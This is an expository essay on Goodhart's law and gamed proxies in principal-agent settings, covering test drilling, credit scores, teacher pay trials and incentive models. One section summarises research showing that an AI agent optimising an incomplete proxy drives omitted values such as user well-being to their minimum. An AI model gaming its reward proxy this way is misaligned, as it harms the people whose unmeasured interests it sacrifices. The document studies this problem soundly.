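# Gamed proxies in repeated principal-agent games: how measured outcomes stop tracking the principal's true reward

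## The game, the proxy and the true reward

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, depends on the behaviour of another, the agent, but cannot fully observe it. The principal therefore judges or pays the agent by something it can measure. Often it does this repeatedly and adjusts its rule after seeing the results, as when a lender scores successive borrowers, a video platform ranks each day's uploads, or an AI developer trains a model through many updates. The agents adjust too. Once a lender uses credit scores to decide who gets a loan, borrowers have a reason to raise their scores even if doing so doesn't make them more likely to repay, and the scores can stop tracking repayment. Repetition gives the principal a chance to notice this, but the results it learns from come from agents who were already responding to its last rule.

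A university, for example, wants to admit students who will do well in its courses. It announces that a test score will count for 60 per cent of its decision and school grades for 40. After reading this, some applicants study the mathematics on the test, some pay a tutor to drill them in the question format, and some have jobs after school and do neither. The university sees the scores, admits a class, and a year later sees the admitted students' course grades. It may find that the test score predicted those grades less well than it used to. If so, it cuts the test's weight to 50 per cent, and the next applicants read the new figure.

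The university is the principal, which sets the rule and learns from the results. The applicants are the agents, who are judged by the rule and can change their behaviour in response. The true reward is the outcome the university wants, success in its courses. A principal usually cannot observe the true reward when it has to decide, and may see it late or only for some agents (the university never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done). The test score is a proxy, the measured quantity that the rule uses in place of the true reward.

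An applicant can raise her score by learning more mathematics, which makes her a better student and counts as improvement, or by learning to spot wrong answers from their wording, which raises only the score and counts as gaming. Agents differ in gaming ability, meaning how far they can or will raise a proxy by gaming, because they differ in money, time and scruples. According to a researchers' account of the field on AIhub, a site about AI research, the first formal work, by Hardt and colleagues in 2015, treated every change that agents make to their features as gaming, and Kleinberg and Raghavan separated out the changes that improve the true outcome in 2019. Whether a change counts as improvement depends on what the principal wants, not on the agent's motives, so an applicant who studies algebra purely to get in has still improved.

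### The order of moves

Each round has the same sequence.

1. The principal commits to a rule, which turns the proxy into a decision or a payment.
2. An agent with private characteristics (ability, family background, the cost of effort) learns the rule and takes an action that the principal does not see.
3. The principal sees the proxy, which depends on both the agent's characteristics and the hidden action, and applies the rule.
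4. The principal may later see an outcome that reveals something about the true reward. It uses whatever it has seen to choose the next rule.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a rule first and the other responds to it. The agent's best response is the action that gives her the most under the rule, after her own costs. For example, suppose each extra point of score is worth *w* to an applicant, where *w* is proportional to the weight that the university puts on the test, and adding *e* points costs her *e*²/(2*k*). Her net gain is *we* − *e*²/(2*k*), which is largest at *e* = *wk*. Doubling the weight therefore doubles the points she adds. An applicant with twice her *k* also adds twice as many, and if the points come from gaming, *k* is gaming ability.

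That result is simple because the rule is linear and the cost is quadratic. AIhub's contributors acknowledge that most of the literature assumes a linear rule, which keeps the best response easy to compute. Their own method also assumes that agents know the rule fully and respond rationally at a quadratic cost, and they want users to check these assumptions in each setting before relying on the results. The assumption of full knowledge could well fail in admissions, since many applicants can only guess at the weights.

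In a single-round game, the principal has no later round in which to use what it learns. When the game repeats, the principal can retrain, that is, fit a new rule to the data produced under the previous one. Over several rounds, it can also observe how the proxy changes as the rule changes. However, the data arrive late. When the university sets next year's weight, its latest grades come from students who prepared for an older weight.

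It also matters whether the same agent plays the later rounds. In the usual admissions model, a new applicant arrives each round and has no stake in how her behaviour changes next year's rule, because she will never apply again. A seller on a platform or an employee with an annual target does return, and may accept a worse result now to get an easier rule later. The principal can also build up a record of that agent. Real cases mix the two. Applicants pass through once, but their schools and tutoring companies are there every year.

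### Goodhart, Campbell, Lucas and Strathern

Four writers in different fields wrote the best-known statements of the problem, and people often attribute the last writer's statement to the first.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, was writing about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set monetary targets. Each picked a measure of the money stock that had moved closely with national income, and hoped to control inflation by controlling that measure. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, he recalls that by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust could explain some of this, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target. He told a conference in Sydney that any observed statistical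 regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

The Reserve Bank of Australia held that conference in July 1975 and dates the published papers to 1976. Goodhart recommends a reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The observation is also weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems. A central bank that picks the measure with the best past record is picking partly for luck, so the chosen measure would tend to disappoint more than the others even if nobody responded to the target. Adaptation is still plausible, however. McIntyre (2000), a short note on the law's history, cites an encyclopaedia's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset and so get round a target for any particular kind of money. Goodhart adds that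 the authorities also have an incentive to show that they have hit the target, and may overlook manipulation to claim success.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar view by studying how governments evaluate social programmes. He presented a version of his paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference, and published it in December 1976. In it he proposed what he called pessimistic laws, at least for the United States. The more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the harder others will try to falsify it, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His examples cover both effects. Police departments under pressure to solve more crimes left complaints unrecorded, which made the crime figures inaccurate.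 They also corrupted the justice process by giving burglars lighter sentences for confessing to additional unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglars had probably not committed.

Tests were among Campbell's clearest cases. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and argued in their defence that the agreed goal was higher scores on that test. If one accepts the defence, the proxy was the true reward and nobody gamed anything. Hardly anyone accepted it, but the line between gaming and improvement was hard to draw, as it is now. Campbell noted that people were still arguing over whether tutors could fairly drill pupils on similar items from other tests.

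The third statement concerns what a principal can learn. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas objected to the way governments used statistical models of the economy to compare policies. The equations in such a model summarise how people behave, which depends on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they should expect. A change of policy therefore systematically changes the model, as Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*.

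His worked example is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment or lost output. Producers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level, so they mistake part of any general price rise for a rise in demand for their goods, and they produce more. Output then differs from its trend by *a* × (inflation − expected inflation), where *a* is a positive number. While expected inflation stays constant, a statistician will find a stable relationship in which each extra point of inflation comes with *a* extra units of output. A government that acts on this finding and raises inflation permanently gets no lasting extra output, because expected inflation rises by the same amount and the gap between the two returns to zero. Policy can also change *a* itself. If it makes the general price level more erratic, producers attribute less of any change in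 their own prices to demand, and *a* shrinks.

The estimate was accurate for the period it came from but still led to the wrong conclusion about the policy. Lucas concluded that comparisons of policies by such models were "invalid regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period". He proposed instead estimating how behaviour depends on the policy rule, which he thought possible only where governments announce rule changes and people understand them. A principal who keeps the rule secret to limit gaming therefore makes agents' responses much harder to predict.

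The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. She was following Keith Hoskin, who had worded the idea similarly a year earlier and called it Goodhart's law. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less you can learn from it about any particular student. As McIntyre observes, her sentence is more general than Goodhart's. It has largely displaced the original, and even the AIhub article quotes it as Goodhart's.

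### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Strathern's sentence covers failures with quite different causes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort them into four.

- Regressional: choosing the cases with the highest proxy also chooses the cases with the luckiest errors.
- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
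- Causal: the principal's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals from the principal's breaks the link.

Only the adversarial variant needs a second actor, so it directly concerns adapting agents, but it can operate through the other three. A coached applicant may add noise to the score, push it beyond the range in which anyone checked the test, or change it by means other than learning. Manheim and Garrabrant also distinguish agents who already had their own plans for the measure from agents who care about it because the principal rewards them for it. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a (possibly invented) story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. University applicants also fit this second case, because they value the score for its role in admission.

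*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections seem fair. Manheim's follow-up, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), partly answers the first. It treats the earlier list as failures that can arise with a single agent, then examines how several agents might fall into them by accident or exploit them on purpose.

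The regressional effect should still be treated separately, because a principal can often correct for it. Suppose the proxy is *M* = *G* + error, where *G* is the goal. If *G* and the error are independent, normally distributed and average zero, the best estimate of *G* for someone who scores *M* is *M* multiplied by the variance of *G* and divided by the variance of *M*. On average, the top scorers are worse than their scores suggest, but they are still the best choice. This may not hold if the errors are distributed differently. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if very large errors are common enough (a power-law tail thicker than the goal's own), proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the highest values of the proxy, even if nobody tries to game it.

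With errors of either kind, the principal could in theory work out the correction from old data and keep using it. This doesn't work when agents adapt, because their response depends on how much weight the rule gives the proxy, so the right correction changes whenever the rule does. Lucas made the same point about macroeconomic policy. A rough test for adaptation is whether the proxy would have failed less badly on applicants who knew nothing of the rule.

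### Three separate harms

When agents do adapt, the principal can lose in three ways, which are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Two hypothetical applicants illustrate the differences. Without coaching, the first would score 70 and the second 60, and each would earn a university mark equal to their own score.

Suppose both take coaching that adds 10 points and teaches them nothing. They score 80 and 70. The university still ranks them correctly, so its choice is as good as before, but both have spent their evenings on something of no use to anyone. Campbell describes a similar problem in Soviet industry, where nail factories with targets set by weight made the largest nails they could. The country ended up with the wrong nails without any manager having to falsify a figure. Economists study this misdirected effort with models of how an agent divides effort between tasks.

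Now suppose that only the second applicant can afford a tutor, a better one who adds 15 points. The first applicant scores 70 and the second 75, so the university admits the weaker student. The applicants may waste fewer evenings than before, but the university makes a worse decision because the scores carry less information about the true reward. This happens because the applicants differ in how much they can game the score. If everyone raised their score by the same amount through gaming, the ranking would stay the same, and a principal who knew the amount could subtract it.

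The remaining harm, misled learning, can occur even when the ranking is right. In the case where both applicants gained 10 points, the university's records predate the coaching and show that students who scored 80 went on to earn 80. This year's student with an 80 earns 70. The university might blame its teaching, or decide that the test has become less reliable and cut its weight. If it cuts the weight, applicants gain less from coaching and do less of it, so an 80 again means something different from what the latest data suggest. Computer scientists call this loop, in which a prediction changes the data it is meant to predict, performative prediction. The loop can occur without gaming. Lucas's producers deceived nobody and did their best with the prices they could see, but the government's estimate of the trade-off still failed as soon as the government tried to use it.

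## Why paying for a proxy misdirects effort

When both applicants took the same useless coaching, the university still ranked them correctly, and the only loss was the evenings they spent on it. Economists analyse this kind of loss with multitask models, in which an agent has several tasks and the principal's measure responds to some more than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) contains the standard model. In earlier models, the agent usually had a single task, so stronger incentives meant more work. With several tasks, incentive pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them.

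Their leading example was an argument over whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the basic skills that standardised tests cover. Both groups could be right, because the same payment can raise total effort and shift it towards the tested skills.

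### How far the proxy points from the goal

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two parameters, its distortion and its risk. His 1992 model already included distortion. In that model, an imperfect proxy leads the agent to put effort in the wrong places, and the principal responds by weakening the incentive.

Let *a* be a list of the agent's efforts, one number for each task. Let *f* list how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the true reward, and let *g* list how much it adds to the proxy. The true reward is then *f*·*a*, the sum of each task's effort times its entry in *f*, and the proxy is *g*·*a*. The principal pays a fixed sum plus *b* for each unit of the proxy. Effort costs the agent ½|*a*|², half the sum of the squared efforts.

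The agent maximises *b*(*g*·*a*) − ½|*a*|². On each task, the marginal return to effort is *b* times that task's entry in *g*, and the marginal cost equals her current effort, so her best response is *a* = *bg*. The principal's goal, *f*, doesn't appear in this expression. The principal can change how hard she works by changing *b*, but her effort always goes in the direction of the proxy.

The surplus is the true reward minus the cost of effort, or *b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|². The fixed sum only divides this surplus between the two parties. The surplus is largest at *b* = *f*·*g*/|*g*|², where it equals ½|*f*|² cos²θ, with θ the angle between *f* and *g*. With a perfect measure, *g* = *f*, the maximum would be ½|*f*|², so cos²θ is the share of the possible surplus that the principal can get by paying for this proxy. Doubling every entry in *g* would not change this share, because the principal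 could halve the pay rate.

Suppose a school pays a tutor according to a pupil's test score. The tutor can put effort into getting the pupil to study the subject or into drilling the pupil for the test. Only study helps the pupil learn, so *f* = (1, 0), but both raise the score equally, so *g* = (1, 1).

| Pay rate *b* | Study | Drill | Proxy (score) | True reward (learning) | Cost of effort | Surplus |
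|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The angle here is 45 degrees, so cos²θ is a half. The school does best by setting *b* at 0.5, which gives a surplus of 0.25, compared with 0.5 under a perfect measure. If it pays more, the surplus falls and eventually turns negative.

Learning, however, rises with every row of the table. The problem is that half of the tutor's effort goes into drill, and the school has to pay her enough to make that effort worthwhile. A principal that doesn't have to compensate agents for their effort may not notice any problem. A university, for example, doesn't pay applicants for the evenings they spend preparing, so in this model it gains from every increase in the weight on the test, even when the applicants and the university together lose.

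Data from before the scheme may not reveal the distortion either, for the reason Lucas gave. If no tutor used drill then, scores and learning would match perfectly in the school's records, even though the angle would still be 45 degrees.

### When the true reward itself falls

For learning to fall in the tutor's case, the example needs something more, such as a harmful task. If each unit of drill puts the pupil off the subject and destroys two units of learning, *f* is (1, −2) and the true reward is −*b*, so any payment reduces learning. If each unit of drill destroys only half a unit, *f* is (1, −0.5) and learning still rises by half a unit for each unit of *b*. The true reward falls only if *f*·*g* is negative.

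Fixing the agent's total effort can have the same effect even when no task is harmful. Suppose the lesson's length fixes the tutor's total effort at one unit. If study and drill raise the score equally, she splits the lesson evenly at any pay rate. But if drill raises the score twice as fast, so that *g* = (1, 2), she puts (1 − *b*)/2 into study and (1 + *b*)/2 into drill. As *b* goes from 0 to 1, the score rises from 1.5 to 2 while learning falls from 0.5 to 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom use a softer version of this limit for most of their results, in which the agent's cost depends on her total effort, so attention to one task raises the cost of attention to the others.

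*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how bad outcomes can get when an agent keeps optimising a proxy that includes only some of the attributes the principal cares about. The principal prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Unlike the tutor, this agent loses nothing by exerting more effort, so it optimises the proxy indefinitely.

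If this process settles down, it does so with every omitted attribute at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could take a little more from an omitted attribute and spend it on one that counts. This may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome is certain to be bad, in the sense that the true reward ends up below any level one cares to name:

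- For any level of true reward, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set (closed and bounded). Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

If the first condition holds, the guarantee applies to any proxy that omits at least one attribute and rises with each attribute it includes. If the condition fails, there is at least one such proxy for which the guarantee doesn't hold. Under some further technical assumptions, the condition is met when, for example, the extra value each attribute yields per unit of resources decreases toward zero as the attribute grows. It can fail if the principal is always willing to swap one attribute for another at the rate the resources allow.

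Their example is a content platform that values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but includes only the first two in its proxy. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 2 and the other two at 6, for a total of 16. As the platform maximizes its proxy, the sum of revenue and quality, the total can first rise to 20, with all four at 5, and then fall to about 14.1, with revenue and quality near 7.1 and the other two at zero.

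That loss is modest, and in this example it is bounded. Because of the squares, pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The theorem applies only if the agent can always gain by lowering an omitted attribute further. I expect many ordinary proxies not to meet this condition, since laws or departing customers often limit how far an omitted attribute can fall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the principal can do better by regularly revising the proxy to reward whichever attributes currently give it the most value per unit of resources. Each step then improves the true reward, provided that the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the principal revises the proxy. The principal must also know how much it values the attributes that it left out of the proxy. The agent in their model never anticipates the next revision,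 which makes the principal's task easier than it would be with an agent that does, such as a school that has seen the exam rules change before.

### Weak incentives and extra measures

Risk, Baker's other parameter, is a separate reason for the principal to pay less for the proxy. If luck affects the score, performance pay makes the agent's income uncertain, and a risk-averse agent will want compensation for that. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this compensation is ½*rσ*²*b*², where *r* is the agent's risk aversion and *σ*² is the variance of the luck. The best rate becomes *f*·*g*/(|*g*|² + *rσ*²). If *rσ*² is 1 for the tutor, her best rate falls from a half to a third, and the surplus from a quarter to a sixth. The school could reduce *σ*² by testing pupils more often and averaging the results, but the angle between *f* and *g* would still be 45 degrees.

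How much the principal should pay for measured work also depends on the work it can't measure. Suppose test scores reflect a teacher's work on basic skills but not on higher-order thinking. Leaving luck aside, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best rate for the measured task is its own value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If a unit of basic teaching is worth 3 and displaces half a unit of higher-order teaching worth 4 per unit, the rate should be 1. If it displaces a whole unit, the formula gives −1, but a negative rate would pay the teacher to lower scores on purpose, which usually takes no effort, so the practical rate is zero. If teaching basic skills instead makes higher-order teaching easier, the principal should pay more than 3.

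In a model of home building, the best bonus rate for finishing on time is exactly zero, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but can't measure his attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. The builder cares only about his total effort, not how he divides it, so even a tiny bonus for punctuality makes him put all his effort into finishing on time. On a fixed wage, he is still willing to do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the homeowner asks.

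This result depends heavily on assuming that the builder will work without a bonus and has no preference between the tasks. With less extreme assumptions, the best bonus would usually be small but positive. Still, the model may help explain why employers use strong incentives less often than one-task theories predict. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast food, where franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of each extra dollar of sales while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. A franchisee has a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value because he owns it, whereas an employed manager on a high commission might neglect it. The pattern fits the theory, although other differences between owners and employees could also produce it.

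Adding a second measure lets the principal change the agent's mix of tasks, which is impossible with only one. Corts (2007) gives the example of salespeople who must both sell and look after customers, and whose employer can't shift effort between the two by paying on sales alone. With two measures, the agent's effort is a weighted sum of the directions the measures reward, and the principal chooses the weights.

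The new measure can be useful even if it's distorted. Suppose the tutor's school adds a test on which drill works half as well as on the old one, so the new test's direction is (1, 0.5). The school pays 2 for each point on the new test and deducts 1 for each point on the old one. Study is then worth 1 to the tutor and drill 0, as the school wanted. This raises the surplus to 0.5, as long as luck doesn't affect the scores.

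But pupils could now deliberately lose marks on the old test. If that rules out deductions, the school's best option is to use the new test alone and accept a surplus of 0.4. The large opposing weights also magnify the effect of luck on the tutor's pay. If the two tests have independent errors of equal variance, the tutor's pay has five times the variance it would have at a rate of 1 on a single test. This is why, as Corts notes, paying each worker on fewer measures is desirable when the measures are noisy and workers dislike risk. A new test may also bring its own form of drill, which adds a task as well as a measure.

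The principal can sometimes reduce misdirected effort by dividing tasks between jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is better to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. For example, a school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-order thinking. This seems harder when students learn both from the same activity, as they do in most lessons.

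### Two trials of paying teachers

Some of the best experimental evidence also comes from teachers. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, analyse a scheme that International Child Support, a Dutch charity, ran in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. The charity randomly chose 50 schools from 100 that the education ministry considered especially in need of help, and all 50 accepted its offer to take part. Teachers of grades 4 to 8 could win goods such as a suit or a tea set, worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a month's salary. Prizes depended on the school's average score in government exams. Twenty-four schools could win, some for the highest scores and others for the greatest improvement.

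The designers had anticipated gaming. The formula counted every pupil enrolled at the start and gave absentees a very low mark (15 in most subjects and zero in English) to stop schools from pushing out weak pupils. It also ignored later arrivals so that schools wouldn't recruit strong ones. The charity set its own exams as well, which carried no reward.

By the second year, the scheme schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the prize formula. About two-thirds of this lead came from more pupils sitting the exam. The dropout rate hadn't changed, so teachers had mostly got pupils who were already enrolled to turn up on the day. A rule against another kind of gaming had made this an easier way to win.

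Among pupils who sat the government exams, scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. On the charity's unrewarded exams, the estimated effect was about zero. That contrast looks like clear evidence of drill, but the estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them is not statistically significant. Other results make drill more plausible. Headmasters reported more test-preparation sessions, and pupils in the scheme schools did relatively better on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank ones, though the comparison used only four multiple-choice questions. Teachers were absent about as often as before, roughly a fifth of the time, and set no more homework. (Three-quarters of those interviewed said they had set more, but their pupils' reports didn't bear this out.)

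The lead on the prize formula and the extra exam attendance both disappeared the year after the scheme ended. It is less clear whether pupils kept their learning gains. Glewwe and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of the paper that the pupils did not. The published paper is more cautious, because so many pupils had left the sample by that year that the data are consistent with pupils keeping all of their gains, none of them, or anything in between.

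The Kenyan teachers resemble the tutor in the table more than the tutor with a fixed lesson. They seem to have added preparation sessions to their existing work, and none of the broader outcomes got measurably worse. They also weren't putting in the willing, unmeasured effort on a fixed salary that Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder does. A fifth of teachers were absent on a typical day, so there was less good work for an incentive to displace.

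A later trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had much better results. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) found that after two years, pupils in incentive schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in other schools. They did better on both conceptual and mechanical questions, and in subjects that carried no reward. The sample was far larger, with about 500 schools and 55,000 pupils according to Marginal Revolution's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009), a blog post on the working paper. According to PDEL's *Teacher Performance Pay*, a summary from a research lab at the University of California, San Diego, incentive schools lost no more pupils than the others, and the bonuses were three times as cost-effective as giving schools an extra teacher or a grant.

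I think the trial shows that paying for test scores can raise learning, but the result calls for some caution. Glewwe and colleagues note, from an earlier version of the Indian results, that teachers there too held more exam preparation sessions but didn't attend more often. Some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple choice, so test-taking skill may account for part of the wider gains.

Several differences could explain why the Indian scheme did better. Its bonuses depended on pupils' average improvement in independently administered tests that included conceptual questions, so in the model's terms the proxy was probably better aligned with the goal. The bonuses were also more generous, averaging 3 per cent of annual pay, or about 36 per cent of a month's pay, whereas about half of the Kenyan schools won nothing. Teachers' training may also have differed.

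The Indian trial tested one difference by paying some teachers for their own pupils' results and others for their whole school's. Both kinds of bonus worked equally well in the first year, but individual bonuses worked better by the second. Group prizes may therefore have held the Kenyan scheme back, but they can't be the whole explanation, since group bonuses worked in India. There is little evidence about the remaining differences. *Pay by Design*, a study that compares performance-pay schemes directly, notes that little is known about whether the more sophisticated designs beat simpler ones in practice.

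## How gaming removes information from the measure

Gaming also makes a measure less informative when some agents can do more of it than others. The tutored applicant in the earlier example scored 75 but would have scored 60 without help. A university that sees only her score cannot tell her from someone who would have scored 75 without help.

American credit scores depend partly on the share of available credit that a consumer uses. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, notes that consumers can lower this share by spreading their spending across several cards, without becoming any less likely to default. The score then reflects both how safe borrowers are and how well they know this tactic. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, find more generally that as the stakes rise, an agent's behaviour reveals more about her gaming ability and less about what she would have done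 without the incentive.

### A linear model

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use a linear model to work out how much information a principal loses and how it should respond. In a simplified version, each applicant has a quality *q*, which is also the score she would get if nothing depended on the test, and a gaming ability *g*, measured from the average. Across applicants, *q* and *g* are independent and each averages zero. The university sees her score, *x*, and assigns her *βx*, which could be the size of a scholarship. It wants *βx* to be as close as possible to *q*.

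The applicant's costs are quadratic, so she adds points in proportion to the weight *β* times her gaming ability, and her score is *x* = *q* + *βg*. (The average applicant adds some points too, but the university can work out how many and subtract them from everyone.)

Suppose the university later learns every applicant's quality and fits a line that predicts *q* from *x*. The slope of that line is the covariance of *x* and *q* divided by the variance of *x*. Set the variance of *q* to 1, and let *k* be the variance of *g* divided by the variance of *q*. The covariance is then 1, because *g* is unrelated to *q*, and the variance of *x* is 1 + *kβ*². The best-fitting weight is therefore

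*β*′ = 1/(1 + *kβ*²).

Putting more weight on the score reduces the weight the university should give the resulting scores. If *k* is zero, *β*′ is always 1, no matter how much everyone games.

The university's mistake about an applicant is *βx* − *q*, or *β*²*g* − (1 − *β*)*q*. Its mean squared error is

(1 − *β*)² + *kβ*⁴.

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in quality. The second is the noise from gaming. It grows with the fourth power of the weight because a higher weight makes applicants game more and also multiplies the effect of their gaming on the decision.

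When *k* = 1, applicants differ as much in gaming ability as in quality. Before the test affects scholarships, scores equal quality, so a line fitted to them has a slope of 1. If the university uses that slope as its weight on the score, applicants game the test and the error rises to 1. Ignoring the score and giving everyone the average scholarship would produce the same error. At *k* = 10, the same weight would give an error of 10, which is much worse than ignoring the score.

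A more careful university might look for a weight that is still the best fit after applicants have responded to it. This is a stable rule, which Frankel and Kartik call a fixed point. At *k* = 1 it solves *β* = 1/(1 + *β*²), which gives a weight of about 0.68 and an error of about 0.32. (Whether a university that keeps refitting its rule would ever arrive there is a separate question.)

### Using the score less than it seems to deserve

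The error is smallest, at about 0.29, when the weight is about 0.59, so the stable weight is not the best one. Splitting the error into two parts, as Frankel and Kartik do, helps explain why. Lost information is the error that would remain even if the university used the gamed scores as well as it could. Misuse is the extra error from choosing a weight other than the best-fitting one.

| Weight *β* | Best-fitting weight *β*′ | Lost information | Misuse | Total error |
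|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the university lowers the weight slightly from its stable value, it loses less information and misuse barely rises, because misuse is at its minimum of zero there. Lowering the weight by 0.01 reduces lost information by about 0.006 and increases misuse by only about 0.0004. The university gains by lowering the weight further until any additional cut would increase misuse as much as it reduces lost information.

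The lower weight is hard to stick to. Once applicants have prepared for a weight of 0.59 and the scores are in, the university can see that 0.74 would predict quality better. If it switched without warning, its error would fall to 0.26. But if applicants expect the switch, they prepare for 0.74, and the university's error is 0.37, which is worse than under the stable rule. To benefit from 0.59, the university has to convince applicants in advance that it won't switch, even though switching would improve its predictions.

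Competition makes it harder to commit to using data less. A bank that deliberately used credit data less than its rivals would misprice its loans, and applicants would still manage their scores for the other banks. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the stable rule as a prediction of what a competitive market will do. They expect admissions to become less accurate as more colleges compete, and suggest that a government could help by making everyone use the data less. A dominant search engine or shopping site can more easily commit on its own, because websites and sellers respond mainly to its rule.

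Extra users of a score can also make it less useful to the existing ones, as Frankel and Kartik showed in 2019. Suppose a second university starts offering the same scholarships to the same applicants based on the same test, and applicants value both equally. Each point now earns twice as much, so applicants add twice as many points at any given weight. With *k* = 1, the stable weight falls from 0.68 to 0.5 for both universities, and the error rises from 0.32 to 0.5.

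Commitment reduces the error only slightly in this version of the model. The best weight is always between 79 and 100 per cent of the stable one, and even at *k* = 10 the error only falls from 0.61 to 0.57. Most of the improvement comes from allowing for gaming at all. The available evidence doesn't separate the benefit of allowing for gaming from the benefit of commitment. Ball cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which a rule designed around people's responses beat one that ignored them. That supports anticipating manipulation, but it doesn't show that committing to a lower weight beats a stable rule.

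### When everyone games equally

If all applicants have the same gaming ability, *k* is zero and the university can recover quality exactly by subtracting the points everyone adds. But no applicant can safely stop gaming, because if the university deducts 10 points from every score, someone who skips the coaching looks 10 points weaker than she is.

Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, analyses a similar trap in careers. A manager has no bonus contract, but employers set her next wage by judging her ability from her past performance, so she works harder to look more able. In the standard version, nobody knows her ability at the start, including her, and everyone finds effort equally burdensome. Employers can then predict how hard she will work and allow for it when they judge her results. Their estimate of her ability is right on average, but she still works hard because,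 if she eased off, they would mistake her weaker results for lower ability. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrects some of the mathematics but leaves the results qualitatively the same. Unlike drill, which produces nothing for the university, the manager's effort produces something for her employer.

With several measures, some differences in gaming ability are harmless too. Ball shows that the principal loses nothing if gaming adds the same total to everyone's final assessment. For example, one applicant might be good at polishing essays and another at test technique. If the two advantages are worth the same under the rule, gaming doesn't change how the applicants compare.

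A measure with a ceiling can lose information even if everyone has the same gaming ability, because agents can bunch at the top. Frankel and Kartik give a model with a pass-fail test. Suppose half of the applicants have a quality of 1 and always pass. The rest have a quality of 0, but each can pass at a cost of 0.3 on the scholarship scale. If the university awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, everyone passes, and its mean squared error is 0.5. Under the stable rule, a pass earns 0.5, since half of those who pass are good. This still exceeds the cost of gaming, so everyone still passes, and the error is 0.25.

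The university does best by awarding 0.65 for a pass and 0.35 for a fail. The difference equals the cost of gaming, so weak applicants gain nothing by gaming, and the test separates the two groups perfectly. (A slightly smaller difference would make them strictly prefer to fail.) The error falls to about 0.12. But the university must keep to these awards even after the test has shown it who is good. If applicants expected it to switch to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the weak ones would game again.

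### Several measures and a go-between

Most principals combine several measures, some easier to game than others. The model suggests relying more on those where agents' gaming abilities differ less. A credit score, for example, might give more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history and less to her current use of credit, if the history is harder to manipulate.

Ball adds a third party to the game. A scoring company, such as the one behind the FICO credit score, sees all of a borrower's measures and publishes a formula that combines them into one number, which is all the lender sees. The company wants the lender's decisions to be accurate, and it can commit to its formula even though the lender cannot commit to anything. The lender usually does worse with the full data than with the score alone, because it will use whatever it sees in the way that looks best at the time, and borrowers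 know this.

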